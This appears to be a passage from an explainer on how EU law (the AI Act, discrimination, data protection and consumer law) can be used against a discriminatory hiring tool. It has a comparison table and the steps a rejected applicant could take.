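| AI Act, national authority | Faulty data, tests, documents or oversight | At most 15 working days to correct a breach, once the authority has established it | Taxpayers, with documents that the provider has to prepare |
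| AI Act, AI Office | Badly managed risks from general-purpose models | No formal case five months after the first disclosure | Taxpayers and the supplier |
| Discrimination law | Unfair treatment, with or without AI | About three years in the iTutorGroup case | A public agency, or applicants and their lawyers |
| Data protection law | Unlawful use of personal data, and decisions that people cannot understand or challenge | Often years | Taxpayers |
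| Consumer law | False or unsupported claims | Often years | Taxpayers |

An applicant whom the invented firm rejects in December 2026 cannot yet use the AI Act's rules on hiring tools. The cheapest first step is to request a copy of their data under data protection law. The firm must normally answer within a month, free of charge. The reply should include the applicant's score but won't include anyone else's, so the applicant still cannot tell whether the tool ranks people from group B lower.

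Proving that a hiring tool discriminates takes the results of hundreds of applicants, which few individuals can collect. A trade union or a public equality body could ask many applicants to request their scores and then pool them. If the pooled scores suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove that there was none. The employer's own test records are then valuable in court, if the tests were good enough to show how the tool treats each group.
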